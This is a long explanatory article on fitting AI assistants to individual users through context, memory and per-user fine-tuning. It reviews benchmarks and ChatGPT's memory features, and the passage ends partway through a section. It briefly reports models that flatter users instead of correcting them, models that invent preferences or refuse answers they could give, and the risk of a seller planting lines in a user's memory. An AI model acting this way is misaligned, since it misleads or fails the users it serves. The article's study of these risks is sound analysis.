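# Memory, per-user fine-tuning and context as ways of aligning an AI assistant to one person

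## What it means to align an assistant to one person

Personalized alignment means fitting an AI assistant's behavior to one person's preferences and values, within limits that apply to everyone. A provider can do this by including text about the person in the model's context, storing memories to use in later conversations, or fine-tuning some of the model's parameters for that person alone.

### How a shared model gets shared standards

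A large language model is a program that continues text. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Billions of numbers called weights determine those probabilities. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running text through it, measuring how far off its predictions are, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. After release, the weights usually stay fixed and all users share the same ones.

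The input varies. A prompt is the text someone submits to the model. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers, including the prompt, the provider's instructions, earlier messages and any attached documents. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Windows have grown a great deal, but long conversations can still exceed them. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) cites a window of 10 million tokens at Google DeepMind, large enough to hold entire user profiles. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT cuts conversations that grow too long, keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

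Fine-tuning is further training of a working model on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for some purpose. Ordinary alignment training is a form of fine-tuning. First, people write good answers and developers train the model to imitate them. Then raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, developers fit a scoring model that predicts which answer raters prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant's weights so that it produces higher-scoring answers. The score usually doesn't depend on who is asking, so this process combines ratings from people who disagree into a single ranking.

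Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, put this as an average. In slightly simplified form, the target of alignment training is

p_shared(y | x) = E_u[ p(y | u, x) ]

where x is the request, y an answer, u a user, and E_u the average over all users. Suppose that of every 100 users, 70 want a full page in reply to a medical question and 30 want three sentences. A model that matched the average exactly would write a page 70 percent of the time for everybody, including the 30 who never want one. Reward training tends to push further, toward whichever answer scores best in the pooled ratings, so those 30 may get a page nearly every time.

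The average also comes from a small group rather than from all users. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most alignment work had relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who worked under guidelines from a few developers and researchers. They called the result the "tyranny of the crowdworker". One of their examples is WebGPT, an early question-answering system that gave mainly Western and American reference points when asked what a wedding looks like.

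Personalized alignment fits a model to the individual user instead of the average one. Kirk and colleagues define it as the conditional adaptation of a model's outputs to an individual user. They compare it to a bespoke suit because the model changes to fit the person, whereas someone who shops among ready-made models only picks the closest fit. The benefits are mostly practical. A user who doesn't have to restate her situation gets what she wants in fewer turns. Speakers of dialects that current models serve badly, or people with disabilities that affect communication, could get an assistant that suits them. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a bioethicist asking about gene editing wants clinical data and a detailed risk analysis, while a member of the public wants an analogy and a plain account of the dangers, and the assistant can be equally honest with both.

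### Three routes in one notation

A model with weights θ gives answer y to input x with probability p_θ(y | x), where x contains the present request and any instructions that all users share. Each answer is a sample from this distribution. Everyone starts from the same base model, so two people who send it the same request get answers drawn from the same distribution.

The context route adds a text c_u about user u:

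p_θ(y | c_u, x)

The text c_u might be a sentence the user typed into a settings page, a profile the system inferred, or a few earlier answers the user liked. Adding it does not change the model's weights, so removing it restores exactly the original distribution p_θ(y | x).

Memory automates the writing of c_u. The system keeps a store M_u between conversations and runs two extra steps:

M_u ← update(M_u, latest conversation)

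c_u = select(M_u, x)

The update step runs after a conversation and decides what to add, merge or drop. The selection step runs when a new request arrives, and is often retrieval, a search for the stored records most relevant to x. The model then answers from p_θ(y | c_u, x) as before. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same scheme, with a function that extracts relevant text from a user's data and joins it to the query. This data includes profiles, past dialogues, documents the user wrote, and ratings.

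Per-user fine-tuning changes the weights:

p_{θ+Δ_u}(y | x)

Training on the user's data produces the change Δ_u. Changing every weight would require storing a full copy of the model for each user, so developers usually train an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen base model (most often LoRA). Guan and colleagues say adapters amount to less than 1 percent of the model's parameters. With this method, the context doesn't have to include any sentences about the user.

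Memory therefore reaches the model through context. A remembered preference and a typed one are both text in that context, though they differ in who wrote the text and whether the user saw it being written. The difference between text and weights is more fundamental. A person can read c_u, which the model uses along with everything else in the context, whereas Δ_u can't be read in that way and affects the computation of every answer, whether or not it is relevant. Some methods fall between the two. Liu and colleagues describe "soft" prompts, which are vectors computed from a user's data that enter the model alongside ordinary text but can't be read as sentences. A provider can also combine routes, such as an adapter for the user's style and a memory for facts about her, which gives p_{θ+Δ_u}(y | c_u, x).

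### Ana

Ana, a hypothetical user, is vegetarian, is allergic to penicillin, likes short answers, and wrongly believes that a supplement can replace her blood-pressure medicine. A system that only matched its answers to what Ana says and likes would treat these four traits alike, even though they need different handling.

Brevity and diet are preferences, and the assistant should adapt to them. When Ana asks for a dinner idea, a three-line answer without chicken suits her better than the shared default. Her allergy is a fact about her body, and the assistant must remember it even when she doesn't mention it. If she asks how to take amoxicillin for a tooth infection, the standard answer is fine for most people but dangerous for her, because amoxicillin is a penicillin. The assistant also has good reason to remember what Ana believes about the supplement, since it affects how to explain her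 treatment to her, but it must not adopt the belief. A memory that reads "Ana thinks the supplement replaces her medicine" is useful, but one that reads "Ana manages her blood pressure with a supplement" would lead the assistant to treat her mistake as true.

Wanted adaptation is a change that Ana asked for or would plainly recognize as hers. Value drift is a change in the assistant's judgments or standards on matters she did not ask it to adapt. One can test for drift by giving the model the same question with and without c_u or Δ_u and checking whether the difference falls within what she wanted changed. Vegetarian recipes are a wanted change, but the assistant has drifted if it starts to grade a student's essay on cattle farming more harshly because Ana eats no meat. Some cases are harder to classify, such as Ana's request for short answers. A shorter answer has to leave something out,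 but if it omits the warning about a drug interaction, a preference about style has lowered a standard of safety.

Besides value drift, four other properties matter in choosing a route:

- Auditability is how far Ana, the provider or an outside examiner can find out what the system learned about her and how it changes answers. These can come apart. A readable list of memories settles what the system stored, and it may leave open which line made the drug warning disappear.
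- Privacy concerns who else can learn about her allergy or her blood pressure, whether from the store, from the trained weights or from an answer that someone else sees.
- Susceptibility to manipulation is how easily another party can steer the assistant through the personal channel. A supplement seller would be glad to have a line in Ana's memory recommending its brand.
- Reversibility is how completely Ana can correct or remove one learned item, or the whole adaptation. If an allergy test comes back negative, the old record should stop affecting answers, along with anything the system derived from it.

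### Who decides what a user may change

Ana's four traits are easy to sort because the example was designed that way. In general, people disagree about how much of an assistant's behavior the user should decide.

The argument from autonomy starts from the premise that shared standards reflect the values of particular people. Guan and colleagues note that preferences from different value systems are often hard to compare, and that choosing one objective centrally risks imposing the model makers' values on everyone. Kirk and colleagues add that control can give people a sense of ownership over a technology that otherwise acts on them. They compare this to social media, where many users feel powerless over the ranking algorithm. OpenAI's 2025 Spec similarly describes the assistant as a tool to empower users, and it puts as many rules as possible at the level that is easiest to override, to avoid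 paternalism.

There are two arguments for common limits, and the second is more contested. The first is that a personalized assistant can harm other people. Few would defend an assistant that a user has tuned to incite genocide, because a user's private taste doesn't justify harming others. The second is that personalization can harm the user and, as its effects accumulate, society. Kirk and colleagues expect personalization to strengthen confirmation bias, since language models already tend toward sycophancy, meaning they agree or flatter when they should correct. Many small distortions of this kind could add up to polarization. Kirk and colleagues also don't assume that a personalized model serves its user's interests as she would judge them on reflection, particularly when the system infers her preferences from behavior. The training signal mostly records what she rewards in the moment,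 which can differ from what she would endorse later.

They propose a three-tier hierarchy in which no lower tier can violate a higher one. The law prohibits some personalization altogether, such as child abuse material. Within the law, each provider sets its own bounds, so one company might permit far-left or far-right models and another only centrist ones. Users can adapt whatever remains, such as reading level, style and what the system remembers. This hierarchy handles extreme content reasonably well but does less for Ana, because her belief about the supplement is legal, isn't extremist, and endangers Ana herself. Mill's harm principle, which Kirk and colleagues cite as one possible ground for permitting personalization that injures nobody else, seems to leave the matter to her.

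How an assistant should treat a belief like Ana's depends largely on whether it counts as one of the values that personalization should respect, and that line is hard to draw. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a personalized assistant asked what happens after death gives a non-religious user an account of brain activity and a Christian an account of eternal life, with the words "Scripture teaches us". The content changes as well as the tone. This case plausibly differs from the supplement because the answer attributes its claim to a tradition the user has chosen, and because no measurement would settle the question, whereas a blood-pressure cuff can settle Ana's. Respect for Ana's autonomy also gives the assistant little reason to repeat her error, since she presumably takes the supplement to stay well.

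OpenAI's published rules are close to that position. The 2025 Spec ranks instructions at five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation. OpenAI sets the system rules, and developers who build on the model set the rules at the next level. A user can override user-level defaults by explicit instruction, while cues, including the user's history, can be enough to override guidelines. OpenAI also commits that personalization in its own consumer products will never override a principle above the guideline level. On a natural reading, what the system has inferred about Ana can override only guidelines, while her explicit instructions can also override user-level defaults.

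OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the commitments on personalization and the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. The revision adds a section on context and memory. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference, should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and should never let inferred preferences override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalization, which is close to the with-and-without comparison for value drift.

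OpenAI gives users the most freedom over style. Its *Model Release Notes* describe settings for base tone, warmth and emoji use, and the October revision dropped most of the detailed style rules, so Ana can have her short answers. On the supplement, the 2025 Spec allows the assistant to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests, while respecting her final decision. In a passage of the October text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also cautions against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The assistant should therefore tell Ana plainly that the supplement is no substitute for her medicine, and then leave the choice to her.

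These are statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in hard cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution instead of a Spec, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic's approach presumably leaves more of the boundary to the model's own judgment, so it matters more that personalization does not shift that judgment.

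## Context: instructions and examples placed in the prompt

The simplest way to fit an assistant to Ana is to put text about her in front of her request. Before the model picks each token of the answer, it computes how much each earlier token should count, an operation called attention, so a line about Ana's diet can make "chickpeas" more probable and "chicken" less. The model's weights stay fixed, so the text has no direct effect once the system leaves it out, but the answers it shaped stay in the conversation. If Ana deletes her profile halfway through a chat, the earlier three-line replies still make short answers more likely until she starts a new conversation.

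### Four ways to write Ana into a prompt

Standing instructions are orders that apply to every conversation. Ana's might read:

> Keep answers under four sentences unless I ask for more. Suggest only vegetarian food. I am allergic to penicillin, so warn me about any drug related to it.

The model has little to infer here, but that helps only in the cases Ana thought of. These lines don't mention her blood pressure, so they give the model no reason to take extra care when she asks about the supplement.

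A written profile describes Ana and leaves the application to the model:

> Ana is vegetarian and allergic to penicillin. She likes short answers. She has a prescription for high blood pressure and wrongly believes that a supplement can replace it.

The model can infer from this profile that gelatin capsules may bother her and that amoxicillin is dangerous for her. It may also infer too much, for instance that she is vegetarian out of concern for animals, when the profile gives no reason for her diet.

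A third form shows the model what Ana chose:

> Request: an idea for dinner. Preferred: "Chickpea curry with spinach, 20 minutes." Rejected: a full page on roast chicken, with the history of the dish.

One such pair could come from a user who avoids meat, one who hates long answers or one who is in a hurry. A second pair, with two vegetarian answers of different lengths, would help to tell these users apart. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, count each choice as one bit of information, so ten choices can distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of user. The allergy may not come up in any of those choices. If Ana preferred an answer that praised her supplement, the example also passes that preference on to the assistant.

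The last form is a long stretch of past conversation. Among months of other messages, Ana's history might contain these:

> "Polish this email: could we swap the steakhouse for somewhere I can actually eat?" … "Too long, just give me the dose." … "Penicillin put me in hospital as a child. Is this syrup safe?" … "The capsules do the job now, so can I stop refilling my tablets?"

All four traits are there, including the mistaken belief, but the model has to find the lines and read them correctly. The steakhouse remark, for example, would also fit someone with a tight budget.

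### What the text costs

The model's weights don't store the prompt text, so the system has to send it again with each request. A 1,000-token profile sent with 20 requests a day adds 20,000 input tokens a day, before caching. With caching, the provider keeps the intermediate results for unchanged opening text instead of recomputing them. This works well for a fixed profile but helps less when the personal text changes between requests.

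Putting a user's full history in the prompt uses far more tokens than a compact written memory. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who move between social media, a chatbot and a calendar, and compared ways of giving a model their records. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4 percent overall with the full history, at about 417,000 tokens per query, and 49.4 percent with the compact memory, at 5,300 tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with the compact memory (51.5 percent against 47.7). But the compact memory loses detail. When a user vaguely recalled an old post and wanted it found, GPT-5.5 scored 48.8 percent with the full history and 6.2 percent with the compact memory.

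### Following a preference the user has stated

A preference in the context doesn't help if the model fails to use it. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test of this, called PrefEval, in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* They wrote 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, covering 20 everyday topics. They expressed each preference in three ways, one explicit and two implicit, which made 3,000 items. They chose questions for which a sensible generic answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user says she doesn't like jazz and later asks for travel tips for New Orleans. They inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat between the preference and the question. A Claude model graded the answers, and a manual check of 200 grades found a 5 percent error rate.

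The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results are best read as history. After ten intervening turns, about 3,000 tokens, most of them followed the preference less than 10 percent of the time. The researchers then added one sentence before the question that reminded the model to consider what the user had said. For restaurant questions while traveling, the share of answers that followed the preference was:

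| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Gemini's jump from 7 to 91 percent suggests that at ten turns it could find the preference but didn't apply it unless reminded. At 300 turns the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, probably because they couldn't find the preference at all. Reminders and similar prompts also led models to invent preferences, or to refuse to answer because they couldn't recall any. Adding further preferences to the conversation improved adherence to the first, even when the new ones conflicted with it. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a group of preferences draws more attention than a single remark.

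Newer models still follow a user's preferences less well as the chat grows. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and five other models on the histories of 100 synthetic users with 1,300 preferences in total. Scores fell as the context grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. At the same length, they were lower when more of the filler came after the preference. The GPT-5 models had their largest lead when models had to write an answer. The lead was smaller on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because a model can pick the odd one out without knowing the user. For GPT-5, a reminder worked about as well as retrieval at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval worked better at 247,000. All the models had trouble applying a preference to a new area, such as extending a preference for cruelty-free cosmetics to cleaning products.

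Changes in a user's preferences add a difficulty beyond length. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) generated six months of chat for each of 360 simulated users. Occasionally a life event changes a preference, and the user mentions the event but not the new preference. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion but wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. Each question offers five answers, one of which often fits the outdated preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8 percent right, and ten models did worse than guessing.

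Those scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, since the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. A change in preference has a consistent but small effect. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower on average for changed preferences than for stable ones, and 29 percent of wrong answers picked the outdated preference, compared with the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly.

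In a follow-up on 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations, a median of 5,300 tokens, and neither model did better than with the full history. Accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini when they added one sentence in which the user stated the change. If a new diagnosis leaves Ana wanting fuller answers about her health, she would do well to tell the assistant.

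### Preferences the user only implies

Many users never describe themselves to a chatbot but reveal their preferences indirectly, as when an email they want fixed mentions what they eat. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use such clues. It has 1,000 synthetic users with more than 20,000 preferences, most of them implied, in histories of up to 128,000 tokens. Six OpenAI models, including GPT-5-Chat and o4-mini, picked or wrote the answer that suited the user 37 to 48 percent of the time. Guessing would score 25 percent on the four-option questions. Cutting the history to 32,000 tokens by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so the models seem to have more trouble interpreting the clues than finding them.

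More worryingly, accuracy fell from 48.9 percent when a preference matched the stereotype for someone of the user's background to 41.6 percent when it was neutral and 33.0 percent when it went against the stereotype. The models were relying partly on stereotypes, so the people whom a shared default serves worst may also gain least from this form of context. When the models had to distinguish another person's preferences from the user's own, accuracy was only 17.5 percent. If Ana plans a birthday menu for her father, who loves steak, the assistant may conclude that she loves it too.

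Training helps. The researchers used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small shared model, Qwen3-4B, on 18,000 similar questions about other synthetic users. It scored 53.8 percent on multiple choice, compared with 45.6 percent for GPT-5-Chat. A version that first condensed the 32,000-token history into a 2,000-token memory scored 55.2 percent. Unlike GPT-5-Chat, both were trained on questions from the same generator as the test, and real conversations may be messier. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore started from 2,500 real dialogues in *AlpsBench*, though a GPT model wrote the test questions and people checked them. They too found that models struggle to extract traits that users only imply. One of their tests covers role-play. For example, if a middle-aged professional once played a student, the assistant shouldn't include student details when drafting their résumé.

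### Training a shared model to read a few choices

A general-purpose model can read Ana's preferred and rejected answers as they stand, but its training didn't prepare it specifically for that. Singh and colleagues train for it directly. Each training step picks one user, puts a few of that user's choices in the prompt and asks the model to predict another choice by the same user. In simplified form, training minimizes

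E_u [ L_θ(x, y₁, y₂, c | D_u) ]

where D_u is the handful of earlier choices, y₁ and y₂ are two new answers to request x, c records which one the user preferred, and L_θ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. After many users, the shared weights θ are good at turning a few choices into a guess about the rest. When Ana arrives, her choices go into the prompt and the weights stay fixed.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and over a million synthetic preferences. On general questions from 1,500 synthetic users, an AI judge compared each method's answers with those of the unpersonalized model, so 50 percent means no gain:

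| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no special training | 63.2% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Untrained model with the user's true description | 90.9% |

The last row shows that a good written profile helped an ordinary model as much as the training did, so the training is most useful when nobody has written one. Preference training with the same objective (IPO) but without the few-choice method also reached 72.4 percent, which suggests that part of the gain has little to do with the individual user. In a study with 50 real people and 11 questions, participants preferred the personalized answer to the base model's 68 percent of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on diverse viewpoints 72 percent of the time. The questions were recommendation-style, and the researchers deliberately left out questions of value.

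Since a written description works so well, other groups train a shared model to produce one. In *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one model turns a user's choices or history into a short summary, and a second model answers with that summary in its prompt. The first model gets a higher reward when its summary helps the second tell the answers the user preferred from those she rejected. The summaries cut the added context by up to a factor of ten and generally worked with other models too, including commercial ones that the researchers couldn't retrain. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, take a similar approach and update the summary as new choices come in. They stress that users can read and edit the summary.

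Both methods score a summary by how well it predicts choices, so a summary can score well without being true or good for the user. If Ana keeps favoring answers that endorse her supplement, "prefers natural alternatives to medication" would predict her choices well, but she could see that line and delete it.

### Preferences in the wrong place

PrefEval's questions all call for the stored preference, so a model that brought it into every answer could score well and still annoy users. Newer benchmarks test whether models overuse what they know about a user. *OP-Bench* (2026) defines irrelevance as including a user's details in an answer when the question doesn't call for personalization. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user who refuses to see tribute bands asks where to take their parents for an anniversary dinner, and the assistant compares sticking with the original restaurant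 to the user's rule about concerts. In a subtler case, a user with severe social anxiety can only manage one-on-one sessions and would like a female practitioner "if possible". When she urgently needs a dermatologist, the assistant makes her mild preference for a woman its main filter.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) sorts such cases by whether a preference dominates the answer, supports it or is irrelevant to it. Ana's allergy should dominate the answer to a question about antibiotics. Her diet should support a travel plan, but it is irrelevant to an explanation of compound interest.

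Current models often leave out personal details that don't belong in an answer, but not reliably. In the 2026 tests by Jiang and colleagues, the eight combinations of model and method scored between 75 and 87 percent on leaving personal details out of general questions. They scored between 38 and 77 percent when the history held a sensitive event that the answer should not mention. Shortening the context did not reliably help. On general questions, replacing the full history with a compact memory lowered GPT-5.5's score from 85 to 78 percent and raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 75 to 78 percent.

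### When a request and a preference disagree

Sometimes a user's request conflicts with what the context implies about her. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, using text that people had written themselves, such as headlines and tweets. Methods that imitate a person's writing did so much less closely once the prompt also asked for a particular style, an effect the researchers call personalization collapse. Instructions to be warm or critical weakened the imitation more than an instruction to be concise did.

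The proposed remedy, PsPLUG, tries to learn only the user's traits that the requested style doesn't account for. It trains on pairs in which the preferred text is the user's own and the rejected text is the model's attempt at the requested style with no knowledge of the user. This produces a vector that goes in front of the prompt. A multiplier α sets the vector's strength, with zero turning the user's part off and values above one exaggerating it. PsPLUG came first or second in over 80 percent of the comparisons under style instructions, but most of the measures used count overlapping words, which captures style and personality only roughly.

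Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the assistant stops following. OpenAI's rule that an explicit instruction overrides an inferred preference of equal or lower rank seems right for what the instruction covers. If Ana asks for a full explanation of a new prescription, the assistant should set aside her usual preference for short answers. It should keep the warning about penicillin, because her request doesn't concern her allergy.

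## Memory: what an assistant stores, rewrites and recalls

Standing instructions and profiles help only if somebody writes them and keeps them current. A memory system does this work using what Ana says in passing. It updates the store M_u in two steps, writing and consolidation, and selects the text c_u for a new request in two more, retrieval and insertion.

### Ana's remark, from March to October

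In March Ana asks, "I'm vegetarian, what can I do with three leeks?" In October she opens a new chat and asks for a dinner idea.

The writing step turns the March conversation into candidate records, such as "Ana is vegetarian", ideally with a date and a link to the chat. A language model usually does this, following instructions about what to keep. It may skip Ana's remark about being vegetarian because she was asking about leeks. It may also keep something that was only temporarily true. If she had said she was cooking vegetarian this week because her sister was visiting, the same record would be wrong a week later. Short records can also omit who believes what, so Ana's mistake about the supplement would be stored as a fact.

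A provider may also limit the kinds of information an assistant remembers. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, it said it had steered the model away from remembering health details unless the user asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). That protects people who mention an illness once and don't want it brought up again, but it doesn't suit Ana, whose penicillin allergy is the most important thing the assistant could remember. Axios also describes a user whose nurse suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results the user had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

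Consolidation revises the existing store using the new records. The system merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and drops what seems unimportant. Suppose the store already contains "Ana asked for shoes without leather". A model that merges this line with the new record might write "Ana avoids animal products", and in October she gets a dinner without cheese. Both original lines were true. If the system has deleted them, nothing in the store shows that the merged line was a guess, and the next consolidation will start from it.

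Retrieval takes the October request and the store, and returns a few records. A common method converts each record m and the request x into vectors, e(m) and e(x), which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts have similar meanings. The system then scores each record by the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

score(m, x) = e(m) · e(x) / (‖e(m)‖ ‖e(x)‖)

and takes the records with the highest scores. "Ana is vegetarian" should score well against a request for a dinner idea. It may score badly against a question about which vitamin capsules to buy, although many capsules contain gelatin. The formula also takes no account of when Ana said something or whether it is still true.

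Insertion turns the chosen records into text that the model reads along with the request. The wording matters because it can show that a record may be out of date, as in "Ana is vegetarian (said in March)", or that it is uncertain, as in "probably vegetarian, inferred from recipes". The model can still overlook or overuse the memory, like any other text in the context.

If each of the four steps handled Ana's diet correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would succeed about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴).

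### Short notes or full records

Designers have to decide how much of the original conversation to keep. A short note such as "vegetarian" takes up so little space that the system can include it with every request, and Ana can read a list of such notes in a minute. But the note records only one interpretation of what she said. A full record keeps the mention of leeks, the date and her exact words, so a later and perhaps better model can interpret them again. It takes up more space and takes longer to read, and it's useful only if the system retrieves it.

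Open-source memory frameworks make this choice differently. Mem0 mostly stores notes. A language model extracts short facts from each exchange, compares them with similar facts in the store, and then adds a fact, updates or deletes an existing one, or leaves the store unchanged. A-Mem writes a richer note for each memory, with keywords, tags and links to related notes, and a new note can trigger changes to older ones. MemOS manages text, cached intermediate results and trained weights in one system.

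The PersonaMem-v3 tests showed that a compact memory takes little compute but loses detail. A short note is enough for suggesting dinner, but if Ana asks in October what that leek recipe was, the assistant needs the original chat. An assistant can keep both, using notes day to day and searching old chats when needed, and ChatGPT has moved in that direction.

### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

ChatGPT's first memory feature, saved memories, launched in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the post that introduced the current system, ChatGPT wrote these memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Ana's aside about leeks might well not have been saved, while "remember that I'm vegetarian" would probably have worked. ChatGPT did little to consolidate saved memories, so they went out of date. According to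 OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, they also were not linked to particular conversations, so Ana could not use a saved line to get back to what she had said.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that it calls dreaming. It goes through many past chats and writes memories from them, so a remark can influence what is stored even if the user never asks ChatGPT to remember it. OpenAI ran dreaming alongside saved memories for a year and says it was never good enough to use on its own.

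Dreaming V3, which began rolling out on June 4, 2026, is meant to work alone. It revises memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for takeout that is still open. With a stale memory, ChatGPT lists places serving food at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore. With an updated one, it lists restaurants near the user's home in California. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five. It doubled memory capacity for paying users, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

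An assistant needs only a calendar to correct a memory about a trip, because trips end on a known date, but a calendar won't show whether Ana is still vegetarian.

The new system has a summary page where Ana can read the highlights of what ChatGPT remembers, type a correction, or tell it which topics to bring up and when. The summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's sources include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT might therefore learn about Ana's diet from an airline's email confirming a vegetarian meal.

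When she asks for a dinner idea in October, ChatGPT searches her history only if it judges that her past is relevant. If she asks for a restaurant, it may also include her diet in the web search, which changes what it finds. A list of sources under the answer may include the March chat.

Some users preferred the old list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one person says they used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change really disruptive. The complaint is reasonable, because an entry in an explicit list stays until somebody changes it, whereas an automated process selects what matters and keeps revising the summary. It is safe to leave a taste for Thai food to such a summary, but not an allergy. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* similarly recommends saved memories for anything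 ChatGPT should always keep in mind. Users can switch back to the old system where that option is available, and they can still put direct orders in custom instructions, which are separate.

### Defaults at other companies

Jeroen Vonk, a Dutch blogger, compared five assistants' help pages on September 6, 2026. As Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, reports, all five could remember things from earlier conversations, even on free plans, but the conditions differed:

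| Assistant | Memory across chats | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Limited on the free plan |
| Claude | Yes, on by default on every personal plan | Only paying users can search old chats |
| Gemini | Yes | Personal account, age 18, activity saving switched on |
| Grok | Yes | None listed |
| Perplexity | Yes, with its own off switch | "Self-improving" memory only on the Max plan |

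On Claude's free plan, Ana's assistant has something like the notes but can't search the records. If the note on her diet is wrong, the assistant can't check it against the March chat.

To use Gemini's memory, a user must let Google save her activity, which Google also uses to train its models. The same setting controls the connection to Gmail and Drive. Vonk found that Gemini drew on his mail and files without being asked, which he considered useful. For Ana, a pharmacy receipt could shape an answer about her blood pressure even though she never mentioned the receipt in a chat.

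### How well it works

OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by three goals: carrying useful facts into later chats, following the user's preferences and constraints, and staying correct as time passes. Evaluators test the first goal with requests that ChatGPT can answer well only if it recalls something about the user. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy so that a flash works automatically underwater. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out what is compatible, whereas with memory it names a trigger that fits the diver's camera and housing. The example for the second goal, a vegetarian who asks for help with meal preparation, is close to Ana's case.

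Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's scores for the last two generations:

| Goal | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The largest gain, almost 23 points, is on staying current, the main purpose of the redesign. Following preferences now has the lowest score of the three, with nearly three failures in ten. Because the tests grade only the final answer, the scores don't show whether ChatGPT failed to store a preference, failed to find it, or found it and ignored it.

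None of the three goals covers leaving out a memory that is irrelevant to the answer. OpenAI's own demonstration shows how much a few remembered preferences can change a response. When asked to plan free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory recommends the city's hawker centers, halls of cheap food stalls that are a local institution. With memory, it ranks them last of five suggestions because this user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. That may be just what the user wants. The answer also begins by listing the constraints it used, so a user would have a chance to notice a wrong memory.

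### Memories that have stopped being true

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) present a harder test of whether an assistant's memory stays current. They study what they call implicit conflict, in which something a user says later makes an earlier memory false without contradicting it outright. Sometimes both statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland, but never says that she has left Seattle. In other cases, a change in one part of the user's life affects another. A user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should not suggest the bike.

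The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, half of each kind, spread over histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario is tested with three kinds of prompt. The first is a direct question about whether the old belief still holds. The second is a request based on the old belief ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a commute plan, that mentions neither statement. A Gemini model graded the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8 percent of the time.

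The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the two kinds of conflict. The first three systems read the chat history directly, though the researchers removed unrelated chats to shorten it for GPT-4o-mini. The others all run GPT-4o-mini with a memory framework, so differences between them come from the memory rather than the model.

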